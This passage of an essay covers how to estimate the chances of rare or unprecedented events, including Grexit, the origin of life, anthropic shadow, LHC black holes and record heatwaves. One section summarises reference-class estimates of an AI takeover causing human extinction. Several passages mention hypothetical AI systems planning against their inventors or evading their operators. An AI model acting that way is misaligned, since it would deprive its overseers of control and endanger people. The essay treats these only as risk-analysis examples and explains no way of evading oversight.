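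Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich replied that this argument is circular. The experiment provides evidence about black holes only if the theory behind Hawking's calculation describes them correctly, and people want such evidence because they doubt that the theory does. If we assume that the theory is adequate, we cannot count the result as support for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the objection holds. Suppose there may be a general principle that anything trapping waves in this way radiates, whatever it is made of. If there is no such principle, the fluid and the black hole each have an independent 20% chance of radiating.

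| Probability of the principle beforehand | Black hole radiates, before the experiment | Black hole radiates, after the fluid does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 87% |
| 1% | 21% | 24% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

The reasoning is not circular, because a person can be unsure of the principle and become surer of it when the fluid radiates. But someone who thinks the principle very unlikely learns almost nothing from one fluid. Repeating the experiment in water or light would help that person less than it seems, because a narrower principle, that only laboratory systems radiate, predicts the same results. This is Goodman's problem again, with the black hole as the unexamined emerald. Only an argument about short distances in gravity itself could decide between the two principles, so the critics are right that the uncertainty lies there.

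### Greece and the euro

Political events rarely share an equation, so people usually count past cases instead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that nothing is completely unique and that good forecasters look for comparison classes even for events that seem unique. One of their examples was the 2015 standoff between Greece's new government and its creditors. Many people expected it to end in "Grexit", Greece's departure from the euro, which no country had ever left.

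The most obvious class is the countries that use the euro. By mid-2015 they had used it for about 230 years combined, and none had left. Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 0.4% that a given member will leave in a given year.

Currency unions in general are a broader class. The economist Andrew Rose counted nearly seventy countries and territories that had left one since the Second World War, and more than sixty that had stayed, an exit rate of a little over 1% a year. But many of those that left were former colonies, which had reasons for wanting their own money that Greece lacked.

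Greece had also just missed a payment to the International Monetary Fund. Carmen Reinhart, another economist, found in 2002 that about 84% of defaults in emerging economies were linked with currency crises, in which the country's money loses much of its value. If we treat leaving the euro as the Greek version of a currency crisis, the estimated chance of an exit rises from about one in a hundred to more than four in five.

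Greece belonged to all of these classes, and the estimates differ by a factor of about 200. To choose between them, we have to ask what produced the outcome in each. A government with its own currency can let it fall overnight. Greece would have had to print new money, convert every bank account and anger a public that mostly wanted to keep the euro. The link between default and devaluation depends on having a national currency, which Greece lacked, so by Bartha's test the 84% does not carry over. In July 2015 Greece agreed to its creditors' terms and kept the euro. That outcome fits the low estimates better, but we cannot judge from one outcome whether 0.4% or 10% was the better forecast.

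### Base rates for an AI takeover

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applied the same method to artificial general intelligence far more capable than people, asking how likely it is to cause human extinction and how much of the world's resources it would control. Freitas-Groff calls the result a rough exercise and a starting point for further adjustment. These are the estimates of extinction over fifty years:

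| Reference class | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average for the first class is more than a thousand times the average for the last. Depending on how the classes are combined, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated share of human resources under AI control ranges from 5% to 60%.

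Estimates still depend on judgment after a class is chosen. Since no invention has caused human extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will depends on how many we count. Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule that gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. Counting seven broad categories of invention would give about 6%, and counting eighty separate inventions about 0.6%. For newly intelligent species, figures for the share of resources that the newcomers take range from 50% to less than one part in ten billion. Some of those figures are based on what humans have done, and others are adjusted because humans are exceptional.

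The method of averaging also matters. For species that met a more intelligent one, the ordinary average of the estimates is 6.7%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, is 0.5%. With two estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The ordinary average is the right one if the estimates stand for rival accounts of what would happen, as they do for any event with a disputed mechanism.

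Critics call this kind of forecasting "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a new class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The second point is stronger. People who expect disaster tend to rely on what humans did to other animals, while people who don't expect it tend to rely on the harmless record of earlier inventions.

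Humans wiped out many large animals by hunting them and taking their land. By Hesse's test, this bears on AI only if an AI system would also want things that people need and be able to take them. The asteroid record is even less relevant to how AI would behave, though it gives some idea of how hard humans are to wipe out, as Freitas-Groff argues.

None of the inventions that people feared in the past could make plans against its inventors, so the record of inventions fits "inventions do not wipe out humanity" and "inventions that cannot plan do not wipe out humanity" equally well. Whether the record should reassure us about an invention that can plan depends on which description we extend. We cannot dismiss the second description as we dismiss grue, because many people have reasons, good or bad, to think that the ability to plan matters.

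## What life on Earth tells us about life elsewhere

People who judge AI by the record of past inventions have many cases to draw on, but anyone estimating how often life starts on planets like the Earth has only one, the Earth itself. If life had not started here, nobody would be here to notice.

Many scientists have still taken life's early start on Earth as an encouraging sign for life elsewhere. Crystals of the mineral zircon show that the Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. Rocks in Greenland that are 3.7 billion years old contain stromatolites, layered structures that microbes build, so life started within 700 million years of the first oceans. One commentator on the Greenland find wrote that life is not "a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing". If the origin of life were extremely improbable, we might expect it to have taken longer.

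An observer selection effect weakens the inference from life's early start on Earth to life being common elsewhere. Such an effect arises when nobody could have observed some of the possible outcomes. Suppose evolution always needs about 3.5 billion years to turn microbes into creatures that can work out when life began. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so life had to start in its first billion years for such creatures to exist here now. Planets of the same age where life started later would have no observers yet. Observers would therefore find that life started early on their own planet, however rarely life starts.

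### A constant rate and an early start

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much the early start can show. They assume that on a habitable planet without life, life has the same small chance of starting every year. If λ is the average number of starts per billion years, the probability that life starts within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt). They admit this model is crude, since life presumably began through a long chain of chemical events, but they think nobody knows enough to justify a more detailed one.

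The calculation needs two lengths of time. Let a be the time from when the Earth became habitable to the earliest evidence of life, and b the time within which life had to start if observers were to evolve by now. We could only find ourselves on a planet where life started within b. The likelihood of what we see is the share of those planets on which it started within a:

(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

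In the more hopeful of their realistic cases, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion. If λ is very large, life starts almost at once everywhere, and the likelihood is 1. If λ is very small, life hardly ever starts, but where it does, the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 3 billion years, so the likelihood is 0.2/3, or 1/15. The early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by 15 to 1.

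That ratio depends heavily on the dates. If evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years and the first good evidence of life dates from 0.8 billion years after the Earth became habitable, b falls to 0.9 billion years and the ratio to 1.1. If life had left traces within 10 million years, the ratio would be 300, but nobody has found traces that early.

Even at 15 to 1, the evidence cannot distinguish one low rate from another. The likelihood is 1/15 if life starts once in a thousand billion years on each planet, and also 1/15 if it starts on only one planet in the observable universe. Only the prior can choose between them. Spiegel and Turner compared three priors, each of which limits λ to between about 0.001 and 1,000. The table gives the probability that life takes more than a billion years on average to start:

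| Prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally probable | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Every average waiting time equally probable | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Every power of ten equally probable | 50% | 12% |

Each of the first two priors settles the matter before any evidence comes in, though both sound neutral. Spiegel and Turner prefer the third, which gives a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 the same probability as one between 10 and 100. This prior still needs a lower limit, and nobody knows what it should be. If we reduce the limit from 0.001 to one start in the observable universe, the 12% rises to nearly 40%. An earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis found strong support for life being common, but it in effect used the first prior, which is much like Laplace's assumption.

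A second case would be far more informative. Suppose scientists found that life had also started independently on Mars, during a habitable period of half a billion years. The probability of this is about 1 in 2,000 if life starts at a rate of 0.001 per billion years, but it is nearly certain if the rate is high. Our existence doesn't depend on life having started on Mars, so no selection effect weakens the evidence. Scientists would need to rule out that a meteorite had carried microbes from one planet to the other.

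### Older evidence and better odds

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long evolution needs. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping treated that time as another unknown. He assumed that intelligent observers, like life, arise at a constant rate once the conditions exist, and that both steps must fit into the Earth's habitable period. He put that period at 5.3 billion years, because the brightening Sun will probably kill plants in about 0.9 billion years.

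Kipping then compared fast life with slow life, on the assumption that intelligence is slow in both cases. This assumption makes the early start least informative, so the result is a minimum. If both steps are slow, then on the few planets where both happen, they fall at two random moments in the habitable period T. The chance that the earlier one falls within the first t billion years is about 2t/T. If life is fast, it always starts that early. The odds in favour of fast life are therefore at least

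T/(2t)

where t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. The answer depends on which evidence people accept:

| Earliest evidence accepted | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast life |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

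The last row comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025). Abiogenesis is the start of life from non-living matter. The last universal common ancestor is the population of microbes from which everything alive today descends. In 2024 a team of biologists dated it by comparing genes that had duplicated before it lived. Every descendant inherited both copies, and the copies had begun to differ before the ancestor lived. The team used fossils and carbon isotopes to convert the differences into years.

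By convention, statisticians call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence", and Kipping stresses that the new date puts the odds above this threshold for the first time. The result holds under most changes to the other figures. The odds stay above 11 however long the biosphere lasts, and at 10 even if an earlier civilisation, now lost, arose 535 million years ago. But the date is uncertain, and at the recent end of its 95% range, 4.09 billion years ago, the odds fall to about 8. The difference between odds of 8 and 13 is unimportant, so it matters little whether the figure is above 10.

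Endres (2025) points out in *The unreasonable likelihood of being* that this ancestor was already much like modern microbes, with defences against viruses, and lived among other organisms. If the date is right, all of that evolved within about 200 million years of the first oceans. Someone who finds that too fast to believe has a reason to doubt the date, and Kipping says his conclusion depends on that date.

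Kipping's odds are likelihood ratios, so someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that life starts quickly would raise that to about 12%. Kipping warns that the result applies only to conditions like the early Earth's, which may be very rare.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (October 2026), Brewer, Lewis and Goodman compared Kipping's formula with one Brewer published in 2008 and found the two compatible. Kipping counts the date when observers appeared as evidence, whereas Brewer took it as given and considered only the date when life began. In Brewer's version, if life began half a billion years after the Earth formed, the best-fitting rate makes that date only about three times as probable as a vanishingly small rate does. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic rates, and *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026)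 takes the same view. This is compatible with Kipping's odds, since someone who began with strong reasons for pessimism could accept those odds and remain pessimistic.

### Is our existence evidence?

So far the argument has concerned only when life began. Most researchers agree with the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that life's mere existence on Earth shows nothing about how easily life starts. Observers will always find life on their own planet, whether it starts easily or not, so the likelihood of that observation is 1 under both hypotheses.

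Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects the argument that, because we exist, life on Earth has a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily. To judge whether a coin that landed heads three times is fair, we ask how probable that result was before the tosses, even though it has now happened. Whitmire thinks we should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began. He expects life's typical waiting time to be either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period, because the waiting time depends on chemistry and the habitable period on the Sun. The probability that life would start here is close to 1 if the waiting time is much shorter and below 1/10 if it is much longer. With equal priors, the probability that life starts easily is then about 91% or higher.

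Whitmire also compares the start of life to a person's conception. By his figures, a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If couples who use contraception are as common as couples who don't, your existence makes it 99% probable that your parents used none.

Whitmire is right that old evidence can still count, as Mercury's orbit did for Einstein's theory. But nobody could have observed a lifeless Earth, whereas someone tossing a coin can see either heads or tails. Whitmire's conception example works because some couples conceive easily and others don't, and most people are born to couples who conceive easily. Life, however, either starts easily on all Earth-like planets or is hard to start on all of them. Whitmire's second version of the example, in which conception is easy for everybody or hard for everybody, is the right comparison,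 but its answer is no longer obvious, because the people who are born will find that they exist either way.

Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about other planets. The more observers the universe contains, the more probable it is that one of them has exactly Alice's memories. If she counts this as evidence for a crowded universe, she can become 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues think this is too much to learn from merely being alive. They multiply the probability that someone has her memories by the probability that Alice would be that observer out of all those who exist, which shrinks as the number of observers grows. The two factors cancel, leaving only the probability that the universe contains anyone at all. If there are a million suitable planets,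 Alice has reason to doubt that the chance of observers on each is one in a billion, but she can't tell whether it is one in a thousand or one in two.

Whitmire has found some support, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) builds on a similar argument. The example of the cell seems a good reason to prefer the other side, although that side's rule also has a strange consequence. About 50 billion people have been born so far. Under the rule, Alice's place in that sequence is ten times as probable if 100 billion people will ever live as if a trillion will, so she should lean towards expecting a short human future. Philosophers call this the Doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues accept it as a mild effect that stronger evidence can easily outweigh.

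### Carter's improbable steps

Carter was mainly interested in intelligence. He noticed that people appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and that the Sun will shine for a total of about 10 billion. These times are surprisingly close, given that evolution and the burning of the Sun seem unrelated. If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve than the Sun allows, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. Carter thought it would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long as the Sun lasts. If it usually takes far longer, it will hardly ever evolve, but wherever it does, it must do so before the star dies, and probably not early on. Carter chose this last explanation and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

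Carter supposed that evolution has to pass through one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is necessary for intelligent observers but unlikely to happen in the time available. If n hard steps all happen in time, the last comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Humans seemed to have arrived halfway through, so Carter first settled on one or two steps. By Kipping's figures, humans arrived 83% of the way through, which is the average for five steps.

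Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, list the five most popular candidates:

- the origin of life
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen
- eukaryotic cells, the complex kind that make up plants and animals
- animals with many cells
- *Homo sapiens*

The match with five hard steps is weak evidence, because observers would arrive this late or later 17% of the time with only one hard step and 31% of the time with two. Kipping's 2020 analysis favoured rare intelligence by odds of only 3 to 2.

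The 4.2-billion-year date for the start of life is weaker evidence that life begins quickly if there were many hard steps on the way to people. Kipping's minimum odds of 13 to 1 come from treating everything between the first microbes and people as a single step. If life was the first of five hard steps, it had to start early enough to leave time for the other four, so an early start is less surprising. The same calculation gives odds of about 6 to 1 when it compares fast life followed by four hard steps with five hard steps in all.

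Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual argument for them is that each candidate happened only once, whereas eyes, for example, evolved about 40 times. One other explanation they offer for apparently unique events is that the evidence for other cases has disappeared. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that they had existed.

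The other explanation is that the first success prevents a second. Existing microbes may eat or outcompete any new form of life, and the oxygen in today's air would destroy the chemicals it needs to form. A step that happened only once could therefore still have been easy.

Mills and colleagues also answer Carter's question about why humans took so long to evolve. Animals need oxygen, and the early atmosphere had almost none. If the air and oceans took billions of years to change, intelligence could have evolved promptly once they had. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason for such a delay, and this is a good one. It leaves some coincidence, since the geological delay is nearly as long as the Earth's habitable life. But a somewhat shorter delay would have been no less of a coincidence, and on many planets the delay may outlast the habitable period. Mills and colleagues do not claim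 to have refuted the hard-steps model, but their alternative is easier to test, because geologists can check whether each step followed soon after the conditions for it appeared.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The same selection effect could hide past dangers to humanity. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that we underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped out our ancestors. One of their examples is a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people.

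Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have an eruption and people survive on 50 of them. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9%, find an eruption in their past, so the record makes the risk look 5.5 times smaller than it was. The deadlier the event, the larger the error. If nobody ever survives, every surviving population will find no such event in its past, and Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on that record. They add that the error is smaller when there is evidence from beyond the Earth. For example, astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies.

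In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years could not rule out even the hypothesis that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years, if observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve. They instead considered when planets form. Frequent cosmic catastrophes would leave most observers on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late.

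Critics reply that the anthropic shadow argument leaves out half of the evidence. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a planet where catastrophes can change the colour of the sky. People who still see a blue sky after a million years have a record with unusually few catastrophes, just as survivors do. But the colour adds no information about the risk beyond what is already in the record, so they have no reason to correct for the colour.

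*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), works this out in full. Suppose nobody could survive a certain kind of eruption, and none has happened in ten periods. Given that we are here, the record would be clean whatever the risk, so the record alone is no evidence about the risk. But our being here is itself evidence. The probability of surviving all ten periods is about 1 in 1,000 if the chance of an eruption in each is 50%, and about 90% if the chance is 1%. Our survival therefore favours the lower risk by more than 900 to 1, just as ten tails in a row would be evidence against a coin that lands heads half the time.

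The two effects also cancel when people sometimes survive an eruption. If there have been k eruptions, the probability of surviving them all is the survival chance raised to the power k. This does not depend on how likely eruptions are, so it drops out when we compare possible values of that risk. The calculation is then the same as estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses, and Thomas concludes that the observed frequency of eruptions is a fair guide to the true one.

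Thomas compares us to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only large fish usually shows nothing about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Ćirković and colleagues treat our survival like the ordinary net, and Thomas treats it like the specially designed one.

The dispute between Whitmire and Carter recurs here. Thomas takes the Earth as given and calculates how probable its survival was. Someone who follows Brewer and colleagues could object that, in a large universe, some planet will survive almost any level of risk, and its inhabitants will be the ones asking how probable their planet's survival was.

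Even on that view, the survival of life on Earth is some evidence that sterilising events are rare. Suppose the universe has 10²² planets like the early Earth. We would expect at least one to last 4.6 billion years only if sterilising events strike each planet, on average, no more than about once every 90 million years. If they struck every thousand years, the interval Tegmark and Bostrom use, we would expect a survivor only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.

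The objection is weaker still for dangers during human history. People have existed for about 300,000 years, and those who lived near the beginning were observers too. If humanity had faced a 1% chance of extinction every century, the probability of lasting 3,000 centuries would be about one in ten trillion. If all human-like species faced that risk, almost all their members would live within the first 500 centuries of their species, unless populations grew enormously. Since we live much later than that, the average risk was probably far below 1% a century, whether or not our existence is itself evidence of low risk.

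## Estimating physical hazards that have never been observed

Humanity's long survival puts a rough upper limit on the total risk it has faced from nature. We can learn little from that survival about any single hazard, and nothing about a newly created one, such as the hazard from a new machine. Scientists who have to estimate one of these risks look for a substitute for the missing past cases.

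### Small asteroids and large ones

Asteroids a metre or more wide explode in the atmosphere every week or two. In 2002 the Canadian astronomer Peter Brown and several colleagues counted 300 of these explosions, which satellites had detected over eight and a half years. They found that the number of impacts a year with an energy of at least E thousand tons of TNT is about

3.7/E^0.9

This formula is a power law, so every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, here about eight. It implies that an impact with the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, like the one that flattened a forest at Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, should happen about once in 1,000 years.

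For a rocky asteroid a kilometre wide, with an energy of 75 billion tons of TNT, the formula gives one impact in 3.3 million years. Astronomers can check this because they have catalogued most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth. The catalogue implies an impact of this size about once in 600,000 years, by the figures in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). For asteroids ten kilometres wide, about the size of the one that hit at the end of the Cretaceous, the formula gives one impact in 1.7 billion years and the catalogue gives one in 150 million. The formula fits small impacts well but underestimates the rate of large ones, and the error grows the further we extend it.

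The catalogue also makes the long-run rate less important. Astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of those will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered ones, so Ord puts the chance of such an impact this century at about 1 in 120,000, compared with 1 in 6,000 for an average century.

We still have to decide how large an asteroid must be to threaten civilisation. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite a 2004 source that puts the chance of an impact that could cause extinction at 1 in 10 million a year. On Ord's figures, asteroids about three kilometres wide hit Earth at that rate. Nobody knows whether an asteroid of that size would kill everyone, because that depends on how dust would affect harvests and how people would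 respond, and the impact record has no information about either.

Researchers have extrapolated in the same way for other hazards. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of catastrophic risks. Some of the researchers they cite fitted power laws to deaths from biological weapons and to solar flares, while another fitted an exponential curve to deaths from influenza pandemics. The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Suppose that some type of disaster kills at least 1,000 people once in 10 years, and at least 10,000 once in 100 years. Both curves fit these facts exactly:

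| Deaths (at least) | Power law | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| 10,000 | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 100,000 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in a trillion years |

Physicists can show that asteroid sizes should roughly follow a power law, because large rocks in space keep colliding and breaking into smaller ones. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect deaths in wars or pandemics to follow a particular curve.

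Extrapolation also assumes that the large event is a bigger version of the small ones. People who dispute the mechanism often dispute this assumption. A record of ordinary software faults would be a poor guide to the risk from an AI system that could evade its operators, if such a system is possible, because those faults would not involve the evasion that makes the system dangerous.

### Cosmic rays and the collider

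Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the machine is far too weak to make one. But some physicists have proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to see, that make gravity much stronger at short distances. If so, the collider might make black holes. Nearly all physicists expect that any such black hole would disappear almost at once by giving off the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted.

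No earlier machine had collided protons at the LHC's energy, but cosmic rays, which are particles from space, strike the atmosphere, some with far more energy than the collider can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (John Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with energy at least equivalent to the LHC's have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the collider's two main detectors over its lifetime, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

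Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in the speed of what they produce. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and could cross the Earth in a twentieth of a second. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can create something almost at rest, and the Earth's gravity would hold anything slower than 11 kilometres a second. Cosmic rays are therefore a precedent for a collider making a black hole, but not for the Earth trapping one.

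To repair the argument, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered what would follow if the black holes never decayed. Most would start with an electric charge, which slows a particle down as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, and both have survived for billions of years. Uncharged black holes would pass through both.

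White dwarfs, however, could stop them. These are the remains of dead stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow in each place, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its ordinary one:

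- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to grow dangerous than the Sun has left to shine.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, yet astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

These ranges overlap, so every possible distance is safe for at least one of the two reasons. Giddings and Mangano also argued that in many of the remaining cases neutron stars, which are denser still, would have been destroyed.

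Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, but this does not weaken the argument from white dwarfs, because nobody has to live on a white dwarf to observe one. It does weaken the similar argument against vacuum decay, a feared disaster in which a collision would set off a change in empty space that spread outwards at the speed of light. Anyone able to look at the stars would be in a region that the change had not reached.

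When a hazard's mechanism is disputed, the best of the four methods is to find a wider description that nature has already satisfied, because this can work without settling the dispute. Giddings and Mangano covered theories with five to eleven dimensions and did not need to know which was true. But the natural case and the new one must share every feature that matters, as Bartha's test for analogies requires, and physicists have to check this again for each new machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, reworked the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful. Some hazards, such as those from AI systems, have no known natural precedent comparable to cosmic rays.

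### Thousands of winters that never happened

In January 2014 south-east England had 30% more rain than in any earlier January for over a century, and the Thames flooded. Forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, wanted to know whether they could have anticipated this. They had detailed records of only 35 winters, so they used a computer model of the climate to simulate more winters.

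*High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues, 2017) uses simulated winters to estimate the risk of rainfall heavier than any on record. The Met Office had already run its model from the observed state of the air, sea and ice at two points in each year from 1980, 40 times from each point with slight differences between runs. Small differences grow quickly in weather, so each run produced a different winter that could have happened in the climate of the time. The runs gave 22,400 months between October and March, over 100 times as many as the records contained.

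The simulated months are useful only if the model produces realistic rain. To test this, Thompson and colleagues drew thousands of samples from the model, each as long as the real record, and compared their average, spread and two measures of the shape of their distribution with those of the record. In south-east England the real record fell within the middle 95% of the samples on every measure. They left out regions that failed, partly because the model does not represent the effect of hills on rainfall well.

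The model gave a 7% chance that, in any one winter, at least one month would break the south-east's rainfall record for that month. The chance of this happening in at least one of four English regions was 34%. The chance of a month as wet as January 2014 was just over 1% a year.

The chance of a new record can be estimated without a model. If the 35 past winters and the next one are all alike, next November has a 1 in 36 chance of being the wettest of the 36 Novembers. The chance of a record in at least one of the six months is then about 16%. The model's figure is lower mainly because some existing records, such as January's, are unusually high. The model is much more useful for estimating how extreme the rainfall could be. From 35 winters alone, Thompson and colleagues could not rule out a 1% chance each year of a month with 234 millimetres of rain. Only two of the simulated months were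 that wet, which suggests a chance of about 0.05%.

According to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*, the British government used the method in its review of flood defences. Thompson and colleagues warn that using a single model may make the results look too certain, and that simple counting becomes unreliable for events with a chance below about 0.1%. They also note that they assumed a steady climate.

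A longer run can fix the last of these problems, but not an error in the model. The test also checks the model mostly on ordinary months, so we have to assume that extreme rain comes from the same physics. Meteorologists agree on most of that physics. Where the mechanism is in dispute, each side would build a different model, and a million runs of either would only reproduce its builders' assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that no tested theory describes how AI will develop also applies to simulations.

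### The heatwave that the statistics ruled out

In late June 2021 a heatwave struck the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record, and officials attributed about 600 deaths in the province to the heat. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) examines the hottest day of each year, using temperatures averaged over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. The 2021 figure was 39.7°C, and the previous record was 34.0°C.

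To estimate the chance of such a day, they used the standard statistical method for extremes. Statisticians fit a curve called the generalised extreme value distribution to the highest value in each year. The curve has three parameters: a location, which says roughly where the yearly maximum tends to fall, a scale, which measures how much it varies, and a shape, which controls how quickly the chances shrink for very high values. If the shape is negative, the curve stops at an upper limit:

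limit = location + scale/|shape|

Philip and colleagues let the curve's location parameter rise with global warming and fitted the curve to data up to 2020. The fit was very good, but the curve's upper limit was about 35.5°C, more than four degrees below the temperature measured during the heatwave, so by this calculation the heatwave was impossible.

They tried two other ways of fitting the curve. When they used data up to 2020 but rejected any curve that made the heatwave impossible, they estimated that such an event would occur less than once in 10,000 years. When they included 2021 in the data, they estimated about once in 1,000 years and could not exclude once in 100. They adopted the last estimate but acknowledged that none of the three was fully satisfactory.

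The limit is so unreliable because 70 years of data is too little to estimate the shape precisely. Even with 2021 included, Philip and colleagues could place the shape only between −0.5 and 0. With their best estimate of the scale, 1.7°C, a shape of −0.5 puts the limit 3.4°C above the location, while a shape of 0 gives no limit.

Later studies mostly blamed the method. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a short observational record*, tested it on climate-model data and artificial data, and found that short records make extreme heat look rarer than it is. The method also treats each place separately, although heat in neighbouring places comes from the same weather. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) models how extremes at different weather stations are related, and Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*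 reports that 96% of the temperatures recorded could be anticipated this way. This is encouraging, but the method was devised after the heatwave, which made the heatwave easier to anticipate.

Simulation did not settle how rare the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave was. In *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, McKinnon and Simpson (2022) searched about 8,500 simulated years for places with summer temperatures similar to the region's. The model could produce heat as far above normal as in 2021, but only about once in 100,000 years at the worst-hit places.

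A heatwave that is very rare in any one region can still be unsurprising somewhere in the world. In *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events*, Thompson, Kennedy-Asser and colleagues (2022) found only five heatwaves worldwide since 1960 that were further outside the normal range for their region. Including the 2021 heatwave, that makes six in about 60 years, or one a decade. If the world has 200 separate regions, each should expect one about every 2,000 years. People studied western North America because it had the heatwave, so the event's rarity there is partly a selection effect.

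The method failed even though meteorologists largely understand heatwaves. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) reports that earlier heatwaves in the region had similar ingredients, but that several of these were exceptionally strong in 2021. Philip and colleagues could not rule out that the ingredients had also reinforced one another in a new way, in which case the earlier heatwaves were the wrong cases to fit. The possibility that past cases are the wrong ones is much harder to dismiss when people disagree about a hazard's mechanism.

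### When the argument itself may be wrong

Anyone who had trusted the curve fitted up to 2020 would have given the heatwave a probability of zero. They would have made a mistake that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe in general terms. A scientific report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only if the report's argument is sound. We should want the chance overall, which is

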